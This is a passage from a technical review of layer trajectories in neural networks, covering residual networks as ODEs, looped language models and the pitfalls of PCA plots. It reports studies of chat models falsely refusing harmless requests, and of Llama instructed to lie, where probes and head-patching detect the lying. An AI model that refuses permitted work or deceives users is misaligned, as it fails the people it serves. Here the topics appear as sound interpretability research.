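The researchers tested whether they could recover a ResNet's states by taking Euler steps backwards. This failed when they trained a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet. In theory the method needs small updates but does not need weights that vary smoothly with depth, so the failure suggests that an ordinary ResNet's updates are too large to treat its layers as Euler steps. The method did work for fine-tuning very deep ResNets that had started with the same weights in every block.

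### The weights of trained, very deep networks

In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) tested whether training produces weights that vary smoothly with depth. They trained fully connected ResNets with up to about 10,000 layers on a synthetic task and on compressed images of handwritten digits. Each layer's update was δ·σ(Ah + b), where h is the layer's input, δ is a learned scale, σ is the activation function, and A and b are learned weights. For the network to approach the usual neural ODE as the number of layers N grows, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/N while A approaches a smooth, non-zero function of depth.

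With the tanh activation, δ shrank more slowly, in proportion to N^−0.7, and A shrank too, with an exponent of −0.2 on one dataset and −0.3 on the other. (The 2021 paper and *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) report these two exponents for opposite datasets.) After rescaling, A did vary smoothly with depth. The exponents for δ and A add up to close to −1, so an ODE could still describe these networks, but not the usual one. Because A shrinks, tanh acts on ever smaller numbers, for which tanh(z) is almost equal to z. The limiting equation is therefore linear, as Sander and colleagues note.

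In ReLU networks, by contrast, the weights followed a smooth trend plus noise that did not disappear with depth, so a running sum of the weights looked like a random walk. Such noise can add up across layers. If each of 10,000 layers adds 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total has a standard deviation of 1. If the updates were 0.0001 in size, as a factor of 1/N would make them, the standard deviation would be only 0.01. Cohen and colleagues argue that a stochastic differential equation, which includes random movements, describes this case better. The randomness is in how the weights vary from layer to layer, and the finished network still gives the same output every time for the same input.

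Cont and colleagues also tested convolutional networks. Across their experiments, they found at least three patterns of weights, none of which fits the usual neural ODE. They conclude that the limit may be an ODE, a stochastic equation or neither.

For a trained model with unrelated layer weights, the Euler formula is mostly a way of writing the additions. It justifies talking about a state "between" two layers, or about running the layers backwards, only if someone has checked that the updates are small and that neighbouring blocks compute similar functions. Some trained models pass part of this test. For example, *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* found that a few repeated blocks could imitate the layers of some vision transformers, and that the directions of these models' states converge with depth.

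### How looped language models work

A looped language model runs a token through a group of layers, then feeds the result back into the same layers. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has two initial layers (the prelude), four looped layers and two final layers (the coda). With 16 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, although the model stores only eight. Huginn's looped state starts as random noise, and the model combines it with the prelude's output at the start of every loop. This step, called input injection, gives each loop access to the prompt. The number of loops varies randomly during training, with a mean of 32.

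Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, with no prelude or coda. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion one. The prompt enters only once, as the starting state. Ouro is also trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so any improvement in its predictions from loop to loop is partly due to the training objective.

The simplest way for a loop to finish is to reach a fixed point, a state that the looped layers leave unchanged. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls a fixed point stable if every state that starts close enough converges to it.

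### Cycles and fixed points

The looped layers can together leave a state unchanged even though each of them changes it. Suppose the state is a single number and the loop has two layers. The first layer halves the state and adds 3, and the second subtracts 2. Starting from 0, the states are 3, 1, 3.5, 1.5, 3.75, 1.75 and so on, approaching 4 after the first layer and 2 after the second. The first layer's update approaches +2, and the second's is always −2. In the limit, the two updates cancel over a full loop, but neither shrinks to zero.

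Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026). They prove that if the loop as a whole reaches a fixed point, every layer in it reaches its own fixed point, and these can all differ. They also prove that once a layer's states have settled, its attention pattern changes little from loop to loop, because the layer applies the same weights to almost the same inputs.

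They tested four models on 256 grade-school maths problems: Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, a smaller model called Parcae, and a pretrained Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They used each layer's state after 128 loops as a stand-in for the fixed point. The distance to that state must reach zero at loop 128 in any model, so only how fast it shrinks is informative. The distance shrank very quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, but Ouro's states kept drifting and never settled.

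To find out why, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights and different arrangements of normalisation. None was stable without input injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but not the one with Ouro's normalisation.

Input injection can help keep the state bounded, as an example with a single number shows. Suppose each loop multiplies the state by ρ and adds an input of 1. With ρ = 0.5, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ρ = 1, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without limit. A plain residual stream behaves like the second case because it carries its old state forward in full. Input injection usually mixes the old state with the prompt through a learned matrix, which can make ρ smaller than 1.

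In a real model, a matrix takes the place of ρ, and its largest eigenvalue must have a magnitude below 1. In three converted models, including the Llama, that magnitude was between 0.45 and 0.52 after training. The calculation ignores the nonlinear part of the layers, and it doesn't strictly apply to Ouro or Huginn, which normalise the stream. But it does show that stability conflicts with memory. At ρ = 0.5, only a quarter of the old state survives two loops by this route. The state in such a model therefore persists less than in an ordinary residual stream, where persistence makes a shared format plausible, and the model relies on the injected prompt instead.

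The state can also converge along a curved path. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model with three separate loops: layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. The steps within each loop shrank quickly, usually within 5 to 10 repetitions. The cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each step turned about 50 to 60 degrees from the one before. Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal, though perpendicular steps would have a cosine of 0.

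They also found that the state moved further between loops than in an average step within a loop, and concluded that loops refine the state while depth makes the larger changes. This comparison depends on the number of repetitions. If the steps within a loop have lengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, they average 3.75, and a move of length 8 to the next loop is 2.1 times as long. Four more repetitions, each half as long as the last, would raise the ratio to 4 without changing the model's behaviour at the boundary between loops.

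Blayney and colleagues report that the vast majority of tokens in their tests reached a fixed point. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that other groups have found orbits and slow drifts, especially on tokens that need more computation. It is unclear whether this movement helps the computation or is just slow to die out.

### Stages of inference inside each loop

Ordinary language models seem to do different jobs at different depths, such as combining nearby words early and sharpening the prediction late. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models repeat a similar sequence in every loop. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, using the entropy of its attention weights, scaled from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (spread evenly).

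In Ouro, the scores rose and fell within each loop much as they do over the full depth of a Llama model, although Ouro was looped from the start of its training. The converted models kept the stages of the models they came from. Their prelude and coda carried out the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Parcae resembled a control model that ran its layers only once. Huginn matched no known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues suspect that its frequent normalisation prevents the extremely large activations that normally drive these stages.

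Two other measurements are consistent with this. Linear probes for the answers to multiple-choice science questions worked best in the middle of a loop, and logit lens accuracy rose towards the end. In Ouro's later loops, logit lens accuracy fell before it rose again. Ouro has no coda, so the loop itself has to put the state into the format used for predicting tokens, and the early layers of the next loop apparently convert it back. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose from loop to loop for about ten loops and then levelled off, which is good evidence of refinement across repetitions.

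So the loop as a whole repeats an operation, while the layers inside it specialise. A layer could also change its role from loop to loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, checked this in eight looped models by recording where each attention head in the last looped layer attended, and found that the heads kept their roles. Even in Ouro 1.4B, where attention patterns changed most, a head's pattern changed less than half as much between loops as it differed from the patterns of other heads. About half of the change between loops was a drift common to all the heads.

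### Running more loops than in training

A looped model can run more loops than it did in training, which would be an easy way to improve its answers if each loop refined them. Blayney and colleagues found that the converted Llama repeated the same stages however many loops it ran, but Ouro's stages drifted from the pattern it had learned. This is consistent with earlier tests by the models' developers, in which extra loops made Ouro worse but maintained or improved Huginn's performance.

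Ouro and Huginn differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which one number, ρ, set how much of the old state passed to the next loop. Training used 8 loops on average and at most 16. With ρ = 0.25, the stages and perplexity stayed steady up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and perplexity rose once the model ran beyond the loop counts used in training.

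This is causal evidence that ρ affects stability, though only in one small architecture. It doesn't show that stable models benefit from extra loops. A model at its fixed point makes no further progress on a hard problem. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence helps or restricts reasoning, and Lippl and colleagues found that forcing convergence made image classifiers less accurate.

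Small puzzle-solving models provide some evidence that loops can improve an answer. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, review several of these models, including their own work. A 27-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 examples gradually removed the rule violations from its Sudoku solutions over repeated steps. Training compared the intermediate predictions with the correct solution, so it directly rewarded this improvement. A simpler model performed substantially worse without a skip connection that supplied the initial state to every step. As with input injection, the loop seems to need continued access to the problem.

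### Do readings agree between positions in the loop?

Cyclic fixed points imply that a lens may read one layer of the loop well and another badly. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, had already found this in Huginn. They gave the model arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and read every state with both the ordinary logit lens and the coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's two final layers.

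The two lenses gave very different results. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for nearly all of its top five tokens. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The rank of the model's final answer therefore rose and fell in every loop, instead of improving smoothly as one would expect from GPT-2. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output must suit both the coda and the next loop.

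Readings from the same position in different loops agree much better. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to Huginn and Ouro, treating each use of a layer as a separate layer. In Huginn, lenses for the same layer and the same distance to their target had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, even when one target was loop 8 and the other loop 12. Shifting one lens by a single loop reduced the similarity to 0.43. In Ouro, matched lenses from different loops had an average similarity of 0.885.

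A lens only works over a limited distance. In Huginn, it could read a state no more than about two loops before its target. In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final output gave only punctuation in the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop gave meaningful words from the second loop onwards. Ouro turns its state into a next-token prediction at the end of each loop. At those points, the logit lens's top token matched the model's eventual output 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop. The next loop then converts the state back into a different format.

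Wang and Reid also tested whether Huginn's state works as a memory. They let the model process one prompt, then replaced the injected input with that of another prompt differing in one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came at loop 12 of 16. In a separate test, they removed the injected input from loop 8 onwards. The answer's median rank in the lens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and soon reached the level of chance. So when an answer stays readable in Huginn for many loops, the model keeps recomputing it from the prompt rather than storing it.

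### Can intermediate results be decoded?

If a looped model reasons step by step, a lens should show an intermediate result before the final answer. Lu and colleagues looked for this in 67 arithmetic questions that Huginn answered correctly, each with a single-digit intermediate result and a different single-digit answer. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, 6 should appear before 7. Instead, the intermediate result and the final answer rose in the rankings together during the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. The two swapped places at around loop 6 in most examples, and the researchers could not explain why.

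Huginn may have been a poor choice for this test, since it answered only 19% of the arithmetic questions correctly. Without written reasoning, more loops barely helped on the harder problems in GSM8K either, where its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped improving. With written reasoning, its accuracy was between 25% and 38%, depending on how strictly the scoring matched answers.

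Wang and Reid found clearer intermediate results in Ouro. One of their prompts asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". From the second loop onwards it showed "Italy", which is not in the prompt. In a longer version that asked about the currency before 2002, the reading of "euro" weakened after the second loop, while "Italy" became stronger in every loop. Ouro correctly answered with the lira. Huginn answered with the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its readings.

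Their other examples are weaker evidence of step-by-step reasoning. When Huginn had to name the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third loop, but Tokyo is the answer, not an intermediate result. When Ouro had to add 47 and 38, "eighty" was readable from the second loop and the full answer only in the fourth. "Eighty" could be a partial sum or just the first word of "eighty-five".

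These are only a few chosen prompts, though Wang and Reid could also steer both models by editing states along lens directions. In Ouro, the edits had to be repeated in every remaining loop, because each loop tended to restore the original content. In Huginn, swapping the intermediate result on two-hop questions succeeded in only 5 of 90 cases. A review of this literature, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), finds mixed evidence for a literal chain of thought in looped models.

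### What the later loops add

Most tokens need few loops. For each token, Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the loop after which the model's top prediction no longer changed. In Parcae, all four versions of Ouro, and a converted OLMo model, the prediction had stopped changing after the first loop for 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. In Huginn, this was true of only 33% of tokens, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

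Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, analysed how the probabilities can keep changing long after the top answer is fixed. Suppose three answers have scores of 5, 3 and 0 at one loop and 9, 6 and 4 at the end. Each score rises by more than the original lead of 2, but most of that rise is common to all three answers, and the top answer's lead over the second grows to 3. Luo and Yu found many such cases in Huginn and Ouro by looking back from the final scores, so their method explains why an answer survived but can't be used to decide when to stop a running model.

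Later loops sometimes replace correct predictions with wrong ones. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% and did not fall afterward. Ouro 1.4B was most accurate at loop 3 or 4, and running it for six loops instead of the four used in training lowered its accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. Two Ouro models tuned for written reasoning did best at the first or second loop on most datasets. This test measures prediction of given text, so it doesn't show that these models also solve problems best with one or two loops.

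The studies disagree about whether harder problems take more loops. In Wang and Reid's examples, easy facts appeared in the first loop and answers to riddles appeared later. Olszowiec and colleagues compared competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty and found almost no difference in how often the top prediction changed or how many tokens settled. Easy tokens may mask a difference in these averages, as in similar studies of ordinary models. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

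## How can a path through thousands of dimensions be drawn without misleading?

Researchers draw a layer trajectory as a line from layer to layer in two or three dimensions. Each state has thousands of dimensions, so every such drawing leaves most of them out, and the choice of what to keep can create a pattern or hide one.

### The data behind a plot

States recorded from a language model have four indices: prompt, token position, layer and dimension. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* recorded LLaMa-7B's states on 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens each. With six measuring points in each of 32 blocks, that comes to about 25 million vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

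A researcher must first choose which activation vectors to plot. A plot of layer trajectories usually uses one token position per prompt, often the last, or averages over all positions. A plot of token trajectories uses one layer instead. Both can produce smooth lines, so a reader needs to know whether a line runs across layers or tokens.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With one vector per row of a table, it works as follows:

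1. Subtract the average row from every row, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which contains the average product of the centred values for every pair of dimensions.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is the variance along that direction.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The first is the first principal component, and its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is its share of the variance.
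5. Take the dot product of each centred row with the first two or three components to get its coordinates in the plot.

For example, the four states (5,5), (1,1), (4,2) and (2,4) average (3,3). Subtracting the average gives (2,2), (−2,−2), (1,−1) and (−1,1). Each dimension has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 4, along the diagonal (1,1), and 1, along (1,−1). A plot of the first component alone would keep 80% of the variance but put (4,2) and (2,4) at the same point.

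PCA suits paths because it is linear. The arrow between two layers in the plot is the projection of the actual update, and the arrows sum to the projection of the total update. But projection can shorten distances and never lengthens them, so two paths that cross in the plot may be far apart in the full space.

### What counts as a row

The meaning of a PCA plot depends on what the rows are. With 1,000 prompts, one token position, 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the main options are:

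| Method | Table for the PCA |
|---|---|
| One PCA over all layers | 32,000 states of 4,096 numbers |
| One PCA per layer | 32 tables, each with 1,000 states of 4,096 numbers |
| PCA on updates | 32,000 updates of 4,096 numbers |
| All layers joined | 1,000 rows of 131,072 numbers |

A single PCA over all layers gives every layer the same axes, so the plot can show movement. If the states move much more between layers than they differ between prompts, the axes will mostly show depth. Subtracting each layer's average brings out the differences between prompts, but it also removes the movement the prompts share.

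Separate PCAs adapt to each layer, but their axes have arbitrary signs and can change order from one layer to the next. Researchers can align them by rotating each layer's points to match the previous layer's as closely as possible. This also removes any rotation the model performs, so if each block rotated the state by 90 degrees, the state would appear not to move.

PCA on updates shows whether layers write along common directions. It discards the position of the state, so it can't show whether the path approaches anything.

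Joining a prompt's states from all layers into one row turns its path into a single point. Each component is then a pattern across the layers, with a separate direction for each one, and a prompt's coordinate measures how closely its path follows that pattern. This method does not assume that the layers share a format, because each layer keeps its own dimensions. But the rows are long and repetitive. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) found that the states of adjacent layers correlate at about 0.9. They grouped the layers into five clusters and summed the cluster averages, which makes the table much smaller but discards the order of the layers.

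Axes can also come from other data. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, fit a 50-component PCA to the embeddings of 150 prompts and apply it to every later layer. They write that the paths reflect actual distances, but the picture omits any movement along directions that the embeddings do not use. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) plots average paths of the model Phi-2 along the first principal component of its token-embedding matrix. Such an axis is not fitted to the path, but it is meaningful at later layers only if those layers share the embeddings' format.

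### FlowLens

FlowLens is a PCA method for comparing whole trajectories across layers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to study false refusals, in which a chat model declines a harmless request such as "How can I smash my exam next week?"

The FlowLens paper describes the method as joining the states from all layers of a prompt into one vector. But its formal definition has one row for each combination of prompt and layer, and its plots show one point for each row. The published curves therefore come from a single PCA over all layers.

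The data were the final-token states of three Llama chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. Liu and colleagues removed the final punctuation and used no chat template. They kept three components because they estimated the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the cloud of points, at 2.98. But data can need more straight axes than its intrinsic dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two axes, and a curve can bend through any number of them.

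In all three models, the points formed smooth curves ordered by depth and spread outwards in later layers. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a consistent geometric structure in the residual stream.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data, which pairs unsafe prompts with refusals. For each version, they measured the cosine between its third principal component and that of the version trained without safety data. This alignment score fell from 1.0 with no safety data to 0.85 with 40% and 0.75 with only safety data. Over the same range, false refusals rose from 63% to 84% and then 97%.

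The score is 1.0 at the start because it compares that model with itself. In a related comparison, models trained on general data stayed above 0.98 and a safety-only model scored 0.84, so the change isn't just an effect of fine-tuning in general. Still, the score and the refusals both change with the training data, which could affect each separately. The third component is also hard to compare reliably, because if the third and fourth eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can swap or mix their directions.

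Liu and colleagues added a loss term based on the share of variance in the leading components, and false refusals on one test fell by 35 percentage points. The abstract says the term penalises concentrated variance, but the formula rewards it, so the result does not establish whether concentrated or spread-out variance is healthier.

### Smooth arcs from random steps

A path with no structure may still look like a smooth curve in a PCA plot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step has an independent random direction.

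Suppose the walk has n steps of length 1 and far more dimensions than steps. The steps are then almost perpendicular to each other. The dot product of the positions after s and t steps is the number of steps that they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t. After centring, the eigenvectors of the matrix of these dot products are cosine waves. The position along component k after t steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the eigenvalue is:

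λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2cos(πk/n)) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The eigenvalues fall with the square of k. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k has this share of the variance:

ρₖ = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. (An intermediate formula in the paper divides by the total variance before centring, which would give only 20% for the first component, but the final formula is correct.) These shares are the limit for a long walk, but they also hold approximately for a short one. For n = 33 states, as in a model with 32 layers and an embedding, the eigenvalues sum to exactly (n² − 1)/6, and the first two shares are still 61% and 15%.

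The first coordinate, cos(θ), crosses from one side to the other once, while the second, cos(2θ), crosses and returns. Because cos(2θ) = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Its turning point lies halfway along the path, and a reader could easily mistake it for a change in what the model is doing.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the prediction with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and it also held when the steps favoured some directions over others. A constant drift puts more variance on the first component. They found this pattern in the weights of a ResNet-50 during training. Apart from the drift, the weights' projected path looked almost identical to that of a random walk.

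Their study concerns weights over training, not states over layers, but the calculation applies to any path of this kind. A real model's updates have unequal lengths and depend on each other, so a fair comparison needs random steps of the same lengths. High similarity between adjacent layers doesn't rule out a random walk, because the states after four and five steps of the random walk already have a cosine of 0.89.

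FlowLens plots many prompts at once, and independent random walks would not all follow one arc. But if each layer adds its own fixed vector to every prompt, and these vectors are perpendicular to each other, all the prompts trace the same smooth arc even though no layer builds on another. The curves Liu and colleagues found therefore show that the prompts share part of their path, but not that the shared part has a meaningful shape.

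PCA on the updates can show whether they have a direction in common. If a path consists of 32 perpendicular updates of equal length, each of its 31 components has about 3% of the variance. A much larger share for the first component would show a common direction. The test needs updates scaled to the same length, since otherwise one long update can dominate.

### Long states, large dimensions and the first token

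Variance depends on squared distances, so a few long vectors can determine the axes. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, Liu and colleagues measured an average state length of 9.26 at the first layer they recorded and 941.86 at the last. A state from the last layer has about 10,000 times the squared length of one from the first, so the late layers largely determine the axes and the early ones appear close to a single point. This growth would produce the outward spread in the FlowLens plots even if the directions of the states had no order.

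Scaling every state to length 1 removes this effect. This is reasonable for pre-norm models, whose sublayers receive normalised states anyway. But the arrows between scaled states no longer represent the model's updates, and the plot cannot show changes in length.

A single dimension with extreme values can cause similar trouble. If 4,095 dimensions each have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 10,000, that one accounts for 71% of the total variance. Belrose and colleagues found that such dimensions appear at some layers and not at others, so the path may seem to jump where one appears. Researchers can remove the largest dimensions or rescale all of them to equal variance, then check whether the path keeps its shape. Rescaling each layer separately would introduce a new distortion, because the axes would have different units at each layer.

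The first token of a text is another common outlier. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* found that the first token's states are much longer than the others in both GPT-2 and LLaMa. In LLaMa, this happens even when the first token is an ordinary word rather than the special marker that normally starts a text. A single state of length 1,000 among 1,000 states of length 10 would contribute 91% of their total squared length. The obvious remedy is to leave out the first position. Pandey and colleagues instead average over all positions for most prompts, which keeps the outlier in every average, and their prompts of 5 to 15 tokens contain few other states to dilute it.

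The same visualisation study uses PCA without centring, so that zero activation stays at the origin of the plot. The first component then tends to point from the origin towards the average state, and its share of the total sum of squares reflects how far the data lie from zero as well as how much they vary.

### Axes with a chosen meaning

Researchers can define an axis by a contrast instead of letting PCA choose it. For example, they can average a model's states over true statements, subtract the average over false ones, and use the result as the axis. A state's dot product with this axis measures how far it lies towards the "true" side.

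An axis drawn through the averages of two groups needs to be tested on new data, because it can show a gap that arose by chance. Suppose two groups of 50 states come from the same random distribution, with 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1. Their averages differ only by chance, but the distance between them is about √(2 × 4,096/50), or 12.8. When the states are projected onto the axis, the two groups therefore appear about 12.8 standard deviations apart. The gap disappears with new states from the same distribution. Real states vary along fewer independent directions, which makes the false gap smaller but does not remove it.

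The axis may also change with depth. Suppose the difference between true and false statements always has length 1 but turns by 30 degrees at each layer. Measured along the first layer's axis, the gap falls from 1 to 0.87, 0.5 and then 0 over the first four layers, as though the model were losing the distinction. With a new axis at each layer, the gap is always 1, but the plot doesn't show the rotation. To show both the constant gap and the rotation, a researcher has to report the gap along each layer's own axis and the angles between the axes.

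Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured a related rotation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether statements were true or false, and told it either to be honest or to lie. At every layer they computed the true–false direction separately for each instruction. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate at around layer 9, and were almost opposite by the later layers. A similar change occurred when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view.

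These cosines compare two instructions at the same layer, and do not compare a direction with itself at an earlier layer. They can therefore change even if the format is completely fixed. Suppose the model stores the truth along (1,0) and its planned answer along (0,1), with the answer growing to a strength of a in later layers. The true–false direction is (1, a) when the model is honest and (1, −a) when it lies. The cosine between them is:

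(1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

It falls from 1 at a = 0 to 0 at a = 1 and −0.8 at a = 3. A readout of the first coordinate would still give the truth at every layer and under both instructions. Applying an early layer's direction unchanged to later layers would show whether Llama works like this or really moves the concept of truth.

Yang and colleagues summarised the rotation as the largest drop in cosine between any layer in the first half of the network and any layer in the second. Because this measure selects the most extreme pair, it is above zero even for pure noise, so they recomputed it after shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times. The average drop was 1.45 for lying and 1.40 for the left–right task, both with p below 0.0001. When the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion, the average drop was 1.16, but shuffled labels often matched the observed rotation (p = 0.632). The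 paper still counts this task as an example of rotation. Hallucinated answers, which served as a control without rotation, had a smaller drop of 0.88, but it was still significant.

Yang and colleagues also drew the paths of single prompts along three axes: true against false, honest against lying, and successful against failed lies. When the model was told to lie but answered truthfully, its path stayed close to those of successful lies on the second axis and to those of honest answers on the third. A classifier using the coordinates from all layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. For each test, they fitted the axes and the classifier on the training data only, which avoids making random groups look separate. Accuracy fell to 77% for instructions with new wording.

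To test causation, Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. Copying a handful of heads shifted the answers and rotated the true–false direction together, while copying the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that the rotation makes the model lie.

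### Nonlinear maps

PCA flattens a curved surface, so points on different folds can land on top of each other. Nonlinear methods are designed to keep neighbours together instead, but a reader can no longer reliably measure distances and directions on the plot.

t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane to reproduce those probabilities. It is good at showing groups of similar states. The sizes of the groups and the gaps between them mean little, and a continuous path can break into separate pieces.

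UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the plot to keep linked points close together. It usually preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE, but the plot depends on settings such as the number of neighbours. Both methods are useful for comparing many prompts at one layer, but the step lengths and angles they show for a path are unreliable.

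PHATE measures distance by diffusion. As *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes, the method turns distances into similarities and then into the probabilities of a random walk that jumps between data points. It runs this walk for several steps, compares the logarithms of the resulting probabilities, and places points with similar probabilities close together.

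PHATE's walk follows the curve of a U-shaped path, so the plot keeps the two ends apart even if the straight line between them is short. This makes PHATE useful for gradual or branching paths. But if the ends come close enough to be neighbours, the walk can jump across, and the plot will bring them together.

Gigante and colleagues also introduced multislice PHATE, or M-PHATE, for data with a known order. In their version, each point is a hidden unit and each slice is a moment in training. They connect different units within a slice and connect each unit to itself in other slices. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the idea to recurrent networks.

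A researcher could draw layer trajectories by treating prompts as points and layers as slices. The connections between layers would then make each path smoother by design, so its smoothness would not be evidence about the model. These connections also depend on distances between states at different layers, which norm growth and changes in format can distort.

On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Gigante and colleagues measured how many of a point's ten nearest neighbours remained its neighbours in the plot. Across slices, M-PHATE kept 95% and ordinary t-SNE kept 96%. Within a slice, M-PHATE kept only 26%, though this was the best of the methods they tested and ordinary t-SNE kept 6%. Most of a point's closest neighbours within a slice of the M-PHATE plot were therefore not its closest in the data.

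### Controls for a credible plot

A caption should give the model, the token position, the rows of the data matrix, how the data were centred and scaled, and the share of variance on each axis. Several controls can test the pattern.

Pandey and colleagues propose four checks for a plotted path: shuffle the category labels, run an untrained copy of the model, shuffle the order of the layers, and repeat the plot with PCA, UMAP and t-SNE from several random starting points. These checks are more useful than the reported results, since the caption of one results figure refers to "mock data".

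Each control helps detect a different error. Shuffling the labels helps identify groups that arise by chance, if the researcher recomputes any label-based axes after each shuffle. An untrained model shows what the architecture does without learning, but its residual stream may grow at a different rate from the trained model's. Agreement between projection methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because an outlier or an activation vector with a large norm can affect all of them.

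Shuffling the layers is the weakest test of a smooth path. It destroys the order of a random walk just as thoroughly, so a real path can pass merely because it is a sum of steps. A stricter test is to shuffle the updates and add them up again from the same starting state, which gives a new path with the same steps and endpoint as the real one. If this new path forms a similar arc, we can infer little from the arc about the order in which the model computes.

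Claims about distances or angles should be based on measurements in the full space. Pandey and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both measure there and use PCA only for pictures. States with large norms, dimensions with extreme values and the first token can still distort full-space distances, so these distances need the same checks as the pictures.

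## What can be measured along the path?

Researchers have measured layer trajectories in the full space and concluded that the states speed up, circle and settle into attractors. These conclusions depend on how the researchers scaled the states and on the results the same measurements give for a path with no structure.

### Five measures and one small path

Write vₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁ for the update that layer l adds. The main measures are:

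- Step length: |vₗ|. The step lengths add up to the length of the path.
- Turning angle: the angle between consecutive updates, arccos(vₗ·vₗ₊₁ / (|vₗ||vₗ₊₁|)).
- Straightness: |h_L − h₀| / (|v₁| + … + |v_L|), which is 1 for a straight line.
- Acceleration: vₗ₊₁ − vₗ. Some studies use the word only for an increase in step length.
- Effective rank: exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value of a matrix divided by the sum of them all. With one update per row, it estimates how many directions the path uses.

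For example, the path (1,0), (2,0), (3,1) has updates (1,0) and (1,1). Scaling each state to length 1, to match the normalized input that a pre-norm block uses, gives (1,0), (1,0) and (0.95,0.32).

| Measure | Original states | States of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step lengths | 1 and 1.41 | 0 and 0.32 |
| Turning angle | 45° | undefined |
| Straightness | 2.24/2.41 = 0.93 | 1 |
| Length of the acceleration | 1 | 0.32 |
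| Effective rank of the updates | 1.46 | 1 |

The first step vanishes because it only makes the state longer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the general rule for RMSNorm, a common normalisation that divides a state by the root mean square of its d entries. Its Jacobian is:

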